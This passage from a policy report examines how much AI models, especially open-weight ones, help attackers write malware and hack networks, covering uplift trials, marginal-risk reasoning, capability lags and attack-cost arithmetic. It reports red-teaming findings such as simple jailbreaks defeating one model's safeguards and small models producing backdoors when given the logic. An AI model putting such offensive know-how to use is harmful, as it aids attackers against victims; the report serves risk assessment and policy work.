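Uplift can also be a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides people's performance with the model by their performance without it. In the example, that gives 3.6 against a web search and 1.08 against the older model. Researchers can use ratios to compare tasks that are scored in different ways, but a ratio doesn't show how many more attackers succeed. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 and adds 40 successful attackers per thousand, while a rise from 40% to 80% has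 a ratio of only 2 and adds 400. For common crimes, the difference between the two success rates is the better guide to the number of victims.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, the lack of unaided successes may be due to chance. If 2% of beginners can do the task unaided, there is a 55% chance that a group of 30 will include nobody who can.

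### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the baseline central to the debate about open weights. It is easy to show that an open model can help with something harmful. They wanted researchers to show how much it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. Their framework has six steps:

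1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Produce evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The uplift experiment is part of the fourth step. The steps about defences turn its result into an estimate of harm. If 1,000 beginners switch from the older model to the new one, 30 more of them produce working malware. If existing security software stops nine in ten such programs, three of the extra 30 get through. If the beginners switch from a web search instead, 310 more produce working malware, and 31 of those programs get through.

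Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

The framework doesn't settle who has to produce the missing evidence. A developer can release a model with unknown uplift freely if the people who want restrictions have to produce it, but must hold the model back if that job falls to the developer. People who cite the framework in favour of release often assume, without defending the assumption, that those who want restrictions have to produce the evidence.

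### Risk that grows in small steps

Suppose the older model in the example was the last of seven releases by different companies, which together raised the beginners' success rate from 12% to 40% in steps of 4 points. A rule that applies only when a release raises the rate by at least 10 points over the previous one would cover none of the seven, and it wouldn't cover the new model either, even though more than three times as many beginners can do the task as before the first release.

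The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the objection more strongly, warning that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially. It is especially critical of developers who compare an open-weight release with their own previous one. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, every open release raises the baseline permanently. For the same reason, a closed model, which its developer could switch off, is a poor baseline for an open one.

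For a decision about a single release, the relevant number is the 3-point increase over the older model. The older model is already on people's hard drives, so blocking the new one prevents only those 3 points and leaves the other 28 in place. But someone writing a rule is deciding about the whole series of releases, and the same reasoning would have approved each of the seven earlier ones.

Another reply is that greater resilience in society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. The success rates in the example all come from one fixed task. If software makers fix the vulnerabilities the malware depends on, the real task becomes harder, and total risk can fall even as each model improves on the last. That depends on how fast defenders act, which a test of the model can't show.

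*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends keeping marginal risk as the measure and matching the amount of oversight to the model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would get outside audits and continuous monitoring, while one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This saves effort, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the closed frontier keeps rising. A model with the same abilities could need an audit one year and only a simplified evaluation two years later.

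Developers already use baselines that change as other models are released. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines a "Limited" cyber rating partly as no material expansion of the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". For a "Critical" rating, the model must contribute decisively to a severe outcome that would have been impossible with a released open model or a poorly protected frontier model. Every capable open model that another company publishes therefore makes Critical harder to reach. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because that baseline is fixed.

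A trial with three groups, like the invented one, measures uplift over both a web search and an older model, so researchers don't have to choose between the baselines. It needs 50% more people than a trial with two groups of the same size.

### What each kind of test can show

Most developers test the model alone, which is faster and cheaper than running trials with people, and infer from the results how much it would help an attacker.

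The simplest method is to ask the model questions about security. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon combined several public question sets to measure what its model knew about topics such as types of software flaw and secure programming. A low score is somewhat reassuring, but a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, much of which is in textbooks. A person who can explain how ransomware encrypts files may still be unable to write working ransomware.

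Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can apply security knowledge. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the solver proves success by producing the flag. Amazon gave its model forty public challenges and measured the fraction it solved in a single response. The scoring is objective, but a single response understates how much the model could help an attacker, who can try again after a failure. Challenges are easier than real targets in one respect, though, because they are guaranteed to contain a flaw.

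*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) adds that such scores show little about how people and AI perform together. People can lose time on conclusions the model made up, or hand over work that needed their own judgement. The researchers therefore watched participants use AI at an in-person competition, and separately tested four autonomous agent systems with three Claude models.

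Agent tests come closest to a real attack because the model gets tools and a long task, and has to recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used three suites: bounded technical tasks, attack scenarios with many stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. GLM-5.2 did best on the bounded tasks. It also made real progress on challenges it failed, in some cases running its own code on the target or reaching an internal network. A simple pass rate counts these attempts as failures, although a skilled person might have completed them from there.

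An agent's score also depends on who prepared it. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5 with extra training on security work. On CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real software, the extra training raised the success rate from 29.6% to 58.1%, 14.8 points above GLM-5.2. A test of Qwen 3.5 on the day of its release would have found only about half the success rate that someone could later get by training it further. Written guidance on how to analyse flaws helped GLM-5.2 without extra training. It solved 46.5% of the tasks in 15 minutes each with the guidance, compared with 43.3% in an hour each without it. The difference in scores is small enough to be chance, but the guided model took a quarter of the time.

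Agent tests can set a rough minimum for uplift. If an agent completes a task alone half the time, and a beginner can start it and leave it running, the beginner should also succeed about half the time. But people sometimes intervene, and some make the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the person and agent together with whichever does better alone. If beginners succeed 10% of the time, the agent 50% and the two together 40%, the agent raises the beginners' success rate by 30 percentage points, but the two together still do 10 points worse than the agent alone.

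### Trials with people

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should make human trials a standard part of safety testing. They point out that people in current evaluations usually judge the model's answers. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a harmful answer and generally stop once they have one, so nobody learns whether a person could have acted on it or found as much through a web search. At a minimum, they want researchers to measure how well people perform with ordinary tools, how well the model performs alone, and how well people perform with the model.

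One list of published trials has nine entries, and only one concerns hacking. In that trial, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted a security challenge without the company's Llama 3 model and then with it, and Meta found no significant improvement. Because the same people did both stages, practice could have exaggerated the model's apparent help, which makes the lack of a clear effect more telling. Llama 3 was an open-weight model, but its largest version was nearly as capable as the best closed models when Meta released it in 2024.

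A larger and better-designed trial followed in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned. RAND used a randomised controlled design to measure how much access to AI helps attackers below expert level, and 157 people attempted offensive security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was statistically insignificant, and that participants struggled even with AI and almost never completed the harder challenges.

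A statistically insignificant result does not establish that a model gives no uplift. Suppose RAND had split its participants into two equal groups, one with AI, and given both a single pass-or-fail task. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of that size would detect the improvement only about 42% of the time. RAND set several challenges, so its actual chance of detecting an improvement may have been higher. Because small trials can miss real uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim a model is safe decide beforehand how much uplift would be acceptable, then test whether the true uplift is below that limit.

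They also recommend that a trial have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect. At that standard, detecting a rise from 10% to 50% takes fewer than 60 people, while detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 650. A fivefold threshold may suit biological weapons, where the concern is a few people gaining a terrible ability. For ordinary malware, a doubling would already mean many more victims, so a trial of fewer than 60 people would be too small.

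Neither trial tested a small model or one well behind the best of its day. No published controlled trial appears to have measured how much such a model helps a beginner write malware, which is the figure most needed to set a threshold for these models.

The nearest substitute comes from biology. In trials listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic compared how well people could plan to acquire biological weapons with and without three of its models. Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, gave an uplift ratio of 2.5. The cheaper Sonnet 4 gave 1.7 and the older Sonnet 3.7 gave 1.5, but neither of those two results was statistically significant. So the weaker models seem to have helped less, but their help was not necessarily negligible.

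In biology, too, how much a model helps depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on questions and computer-based problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The two studies used models from roughly the same period. Participants in RAND's trial gained little even though their task was done entirely on a computer, so the fact that malware is also computer work does not by itself mean that models will help as much as they did in the first study.

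Ethics limits how realistic these tasks can be. Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack a hospital, so they use safe substitutes and hope that performance carries over to real attacks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this statistically. Their example of a good substitute is one that explains only a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks.

Human trials also go out of date quickly. Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with people on offensive tasks and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made these abilities much more widely available than 2025's language models had, even to people without special expertise. RAND's trial had ended three months before. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured, some may have reached those agents' level by the autumn.

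No one can run a large trial for every cheap model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores and running human trials only when the prediction is uncertain. This would suit weaker models, since they are numerous and already have many benchmark scores. But the method requires data from many trials, and so far there are very few in cybersecurity.

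### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

For an open-weight model, the released version matters less than what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to assess this risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges.

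OpenAI then compared the modified gpt-oss with other open and closed models. It did worse than o3, a closed model from four months earlier that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold for both biology and cybersecurity. Gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI judged that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

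This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, and few developers have published anything like it. But OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could reach High, a threshold for extremely severe harm, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary malware. Three weeks after the release, the researchers behind PromptLock had the smaller version of gpt-oss writing working attack scripts. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because a model can write such scripts and still be far below High.

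The estimate was also limited by the training methods of mid-2025. *CyberFactory*'s gain of 28.5 points on a different model suggests that specialised training can now improve performance a lot. OpenAI measured the most dangerous performance its own team could get from the model at the time, but people with the weights can keep trying to improve on it for years.

### SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2

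SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested both the capabilities of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and how often it refused tasks. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set.

This is the evidence behind Henry Papadatos's remark that the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk. He would be right if, to use invented numbers, a closed model could complete 60% of a set of attack tasks but refused 90% of requests, while an open model could complete 45% and refused nothing. If the refusals fell evenly across the tasks, the closed model would complete 6% of them for an attacker and the open model 45%. The attacker would have to get round 72% of the closed model's refusals to make it as useful as the open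 one.

How often attackers can bypass a model's safeguards is therefore crucial. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a determined attacker may know better techniques, but the gap they found is very large. On that evidence, Papadatos's claim is reasonable for a near-frontier open-weight model. It is much weaker for a small model, because a model that never refuses still adds little if it can't do the task.

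Counting refusals doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what an attacker could have done with last year's open-weight models. It also doesn't separate attackers from defenders, who often need help with the same tasks and benefit when a model doesn't refuse.

### Very small models inside malware

Malware that carried its own model would not need a hosting company, which LAMEHUG relied on, but the model would have to be tiny. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that small are good enough.

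The researchers asked seven open models, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, to write two programs that malware might need after a break-in. One lists a computer's folders, which is a basic programming exercise. The other is a backdoor, which gives an intruder a way back in. Each model tried to write both in two programming languages, and the researchers ran every program to see whether it worked.

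When asked plainly, models under 300 million parameters never succeeded at either task. The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, wrote a working folder program in Python in 18% of single attempts, and at least once in five attempts 72% of the time. For the backdoor, the figures were 1% and 5%.

The same model did far better when the researchers worked out the program's logic themselves and gave it to the model. In the best of the dozen arrangements they tried, it produced a working program within five attempts at least 99% of the time, for both tasks and in both languages. This figure alone doesn't show that a model small enough for a phone can write backdoors reliably, because the researchers had already done much of the thinking. The result also depended on how they presented the logic, and on the backdoor task, other ways of presenting it gave results as low as zero. To benefit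 from five attempts, an attacker would also need a way to check the programs and pick out the one that works, and failures on a victim's computer might attract attention.

The natural baseline is malware that a person wrote in advance, which does these simple jobs every time. Hortea and colleagues conclude that the tiny models are not yet reliable enough to replace it. They also think the models still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware. The largest takes up 3 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and they suggest that defenders could look for the unusual memory and processor use.

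They expect the model size needed for success to fall as small models improve. No compute threshold would detect this change. If Alibaba trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on as much text as its 32-billion-parameter model, training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the EU threshold for systemic risk.

Hortea and colleagues tested the models as their developers published them, and they leave open whether fine-tuning would make even smaller models succeed. OpenAI's worst-case method would suit that question, and a university laboratory could afford to use it on models this size.

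## Estimating how soon frontier abilities reach cheaper models

Anyone who exempts weaker models from a threshold needs to know how long the exemption will stay safe. That depends on the capability lag, which is how long a cheaper or open-weight model takes to reach a level of ability after a frontier model does. Recent estimates of the lag for hacking range from about four to ten months. They all concern large open-weight models, and much less is known about models that fit on a laptop.

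### Why abilities spread to cheaper models

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys a better model each year.

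According to the paper, the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, the operations needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these two trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 a year. This fits the paper's main example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

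If the cost falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, matching a $100 million model would cost $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. Language models may improve at a different rate. But if their rate is similar, better chips and algorithms would reduce the cost by only a third to a half in four to seven months, so a developer who catches up that quickly on a much smaller budget must have had other help.

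Distillation from a stronger model is one likely way for cheaper models to gain frontier abilities. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a leading developer can publish its model's weights or have them stolen, which gives other people those abilities without having to train a model.

Other changes make a model cheaper to run or more useful. Compression, such as quantisation, lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. Longer running time lets it check its work and try again. A better harness, also called a scaffold, can also make a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% compared with the best model using a basic scaffold. New models with basic scaffolds did not match the previous generation's best agents. The lag between two models can therefore shrink after both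 are released if someone builds better tools for the weaker one.

### Who gets the stronger tool first

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, gets more ability for the same money.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. As training gets more efficient, the large investor is the first to build a model with a new ability. Later the company can afford to build one, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large investor has a better model.

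AISI's tests show both effects. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In July an open-weight model completed it too, in one of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then reported in December that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.)

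If the leaders keep their advantage, defenders can use the stronger model before attackers have an equivalent. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, the company's limited release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived.

Finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker fixes it and they install the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period when a fix is public but has not yet reached users. For six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. A defender's head start can therefore end early, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in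 a week but a hospital cannot.

The leaders' advantage also matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model adds little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software could already do with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Writing a simple password stealer is probably similar, because once a cheap model can write one that works, an attacker gains little from a stronger model. Finding new flaws in well-protected software has no apparent ceiling.

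The paper starts with a basic model that makes three simplifying assumptions, and then relaxes each one. The first is that every developer's spending stays constant, although the leaders have increased theirs much faster than others. The second is that all developers get the same improvements, although leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. Both differences should make the lag longer. The third is that people can use only models they trained themselves. Open weights make the lag shorter because they let people use models that others trained.

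### AISI's measurements of July 2026

AISI has published the most careful public measurement of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for the closed models that had performed about as well, and compared release dates.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

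| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A data analyst with little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

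The other part used simulated networks, mainly The Last Ones. Completing the attack on that network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when it was new.

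AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but it understates V4-Pro's lag on the long attack, which must have been more than seven months.

The study had only eight expert tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. This matters for forecasting because better scaffolding might fix the second problem without new training. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. But AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of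 the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI also warned that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later tests provide evidence on that question.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, as TechInformed confirms, later published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

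The difference was larger on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for intermediate stages of an exploit, and the final, most serious stage is gaining the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit but never reached the final stage. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. Leading developers try to block advanced exploit work, so a model trained on their models' answers might learn little about it. Nobody outside Moonshot can confirm this explanation.

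Kimi K3 was also the open-weight model that completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If the lag is measured by when a model first completed the whole attack, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview. But it had not caught up with the two most reliable closed models, which completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. An estimate of the lag therefore needs to specify how reliable the weaker model has to be.

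GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's tests it came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, as Kumari reports. On a separate Anthropic benchmark it took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had managed none. So at least one open-weight developer had largely repeated the April jump on one kind of task within about four months. (Anthropic's ExploitBench results can't be compared directly with those for Kimi K3, because the two groups ran the benchmark differently.)

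Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag in hacking still differ. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put it at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and puts it at six to seven months.

| Who estimated it | Models | Ability | Lag in months |
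|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attack | More than 7 |
| US standards institute, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
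| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Estimates for general ability vary in a similar way. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. AISI's trends report, which covered models up to October 2025, estimated the lag at four months on a popular index of benchmarks and up to eight months on the length of task models could complete. To explain the difference, AISI suggested that developers of open-weight models might be tuning them for popular benchmarks, or that these models might struggle more with long tasks. GLM-5.2's results on short and long hacking tasks are consistent with the second explanation.

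### Why a lag in months can mislead

A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable, if the frontier has just jumped. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed with AISI that the model hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But Mythos Preview had come out in between, and it scored 57% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, against 21% for GLM-5.2.

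Average lags also cover only the models that others have already matched. No open-weight model has publicly solved Zero Energy, so nobody knows yet how long that lag will be. If the hardest abilities take longest to spread, these averages will be too low.

The tests can also introduce bias, because the cheaper model is usually newer and its developers may have trained it on material about the tested software flaws that didn't exist when the older model was trained. Qazinform reports that in one of Irregular's tests of finding flaws in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. That code can still help an attacker exploit an old flaw on a computer that nobody has updated, but it is much less useful for finding new flaws. CAISI saw a similar discrepancy in ordinary programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's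 coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that the model could not have seen.

A lag of four months is a sensible, cautious planning assumption for short hacking tasks, and seven months for long attacks. Neither figure is a guaranteed minimum, because a developer could publish the weights of a leading model at any time, which would reduce the lag for that model's abilities to zero.

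### Catching up with a model that OpenAI rated High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity and decided that it needed the company's strictest commercial safeguards. A little over four months later, on 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The two models performed about equally on AISI's short tasks at all four levels of difficulty.

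This is probably the best evidence for extending thresholds below the frontier, but it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 meets OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution, without having established that it met the definition. Matching GPT-5.3-Codex therefore shows at most that GLM-5.2 might be High as well.

The tests were also narrower than the definition, which is about removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers from expanding their operations. A model can solve many separate puzzles and still fail to combine those skills in an attack. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is older than GPT-5.3-Codex. Two models with the same average may also solve different tasks, and an attack could depend on the tasks that one of them fails.

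OpenAI's reason for that precaution is harder to dismiss. If OpenAI had built GLM-5.2, AISI's results would have made a High classification difficult to rule out, and the company would have had to treat the model as High or produce better evidence that it wasn't. Z.ai had no such obligation. The comparison shows two companies treating models of similar measured skill very differently, though it doesn't establish how dangerous GLM-5.2 is.

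### What a cheaper attempt is worth

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model's lower success rate by running it more often. At the advertised prices AISI used, one run of its long simulated attack costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

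1 − (1 − p)^k

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all fail.

Suppose Opus completes an attack 50% of the time and V4-Pro only 3% of the time (both rates are invented). For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.97⁷¹, or about 88%. Even with a 1% success rate, V4-Pro would roughly match Opus for the same money.

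GLM-5.2's discount is much smaller. Three runs at $46 each cost $138, compared with $170 for two Opus runs. If each Opus run has a 50% chance of success, two runs have a 75% chance of at least one success. GLM-5.2 would need to succeed 37% of the time to match that in three runs, so its lower price makes up for only a modestly lower success rate.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. At that rate, it would need seven attempts to have a better than even chance of completing it at least once, and 22 to have a 90% chance. A model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two attempts to pass 90%. Ten attempts are too few to measure Kimi K3's rate precisely, and one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

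Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because a model tends to fail for the same reason each time. Suppose V4-Pro's average of 3% came from succeeding 6% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half. Then 71 attempts at a randomly chosen network would succeed about 49% of the time, not 88%. More attempts could never raise that above 50%, because half the networks need a skill the model doesn't have. V4-Pro did so poorly on The Last Ones that its chance of completing that attack may be zero, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

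Defenders also weaken the case for repetition, because a failed attempt can set off an alarm, lock an account or prompt someone to install an update, any of which makes the next attempt harder. In AISI's simulation, failed attempts had no such consequences.

However, some attempts help later ones. An agent that keeps notes can avoid repeating a mistake, and the ARTEX software that Vapor Panda used keeps a shared record for this purpose. Attackers who don't mind whom they rob can also spread their attempts over many companies, so that an alarm at one doesn't affect attempts on the others. Cheap attempts are therefore probably worth more to criminals looking for any weak target than to spies who need to get into a particular ministry.

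The security company XBOW thinks cheap models have recently become good enough to benefit from repeated attempts. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that testers can give these models more time because they are cheap, and that they then "leapfrog the big frontier model". Half a year earlier, he said, this didn't work because an open-source model would get lost on a long and complex task. On his account, p in the formula was close to zero and is now high enough for repeated attempts to succeed. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in showing that cheap models work, but the formula gives a good reason to expect a sudden change of this kind, because when p is tiny, a small improvement in the model can make a large difference to the result of many attempts.

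The price of a run also leaves out human work. Kumari describes an Anthropic test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. At $100 an hour, that person's time would cost more than the model did. If every attempt needs 20 minutes of help, 71 attempts take almost 24 hours of skilled work, and the saving from a cheap model largely disappears.

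Frontier models are also getting cheaper to use. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and if it lacked the ability, a larger budget would not have helped. Price matters most for attacks that a cheaper model can already complete some of the time.

### Models small enough for a laptop

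None of these lags applies to small models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that hardly anyone has at home. After an ability reaches a large open-weight model, it still has to be compressed into a much smaller one before it can run on a laptop.

In the best-known estimate of how fast abilities reach smaller models, Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell roughly tenfold in a year. That figure is for an average score of 35% on six benchmarks from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, which cover following instructions, mathematics, science and reasoning. For each date, he used the size at the 25th percentile of the models that reached that score, so that one outlier wouldn't set the figure. The trend was similar when he used each benchmark separately.

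If the same rate applied to hacking, it would be easy to estimate when an ability would reach a laptop. Going from an open-weight model with 600 billion parameters to one with 30 billion is a twentyfold reduction. With a tenfold reduction each year, that would take log 20 ÷ log 10 = 1.3 years, or about 16 months. The large open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, so the total would be 20 to 23 months. If the size fell only threefold a year, the total would be more than three years.

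There are good reasons to doubt the faster rate. Puri's paper is dated January 2026, but it uses older data, in which the newest Llama models date from December 2024. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so a score of 35% was modest even then, and a modest model may be easier to shrink than an excellent one. None of the six benchmarks tests hacking. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to score well on such benchmarks without making them as useful as their scores suggest.

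In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming chip could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, a much shorter lag than 20 months. But this estimate also relied on general benchmarks, and Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use might be longer because small models are more likely to be tuned for the tests.

The hacking results suggest that small models trail by more than this on long attacks, since even the large open-weight models did worse on those than on short tasks. But to write a basic password stealer, a small model only has to reach a fixed and fairly low standard, regardless of what recent frontier models can do, and it may already have done so. No published study appears to have measured how far small models lag on hacking or malware tasks. AISI could do much of this measurement by running its 70 short tasks on the best laptop-sized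 model every few months.

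## Choosing what should trigger a duty

A trigger is the fact about a model or its developer that brings a duty into force, so the choice of trigger determines whether a developer has to test a small model. Lawmakers and companies can choose from five main triggers: the compute used in training, the ability a model shows in tests, that ability after allowing for safeguards, the developer's size, and the number of people the model reaches.

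A good trigger covers models that help attackers and leaves out harmless ones, whose developers would otherwise waste money. It must also be easy to apply and hard to evade. None of the five triggers meets all these requirements.

### Compute as a first filter

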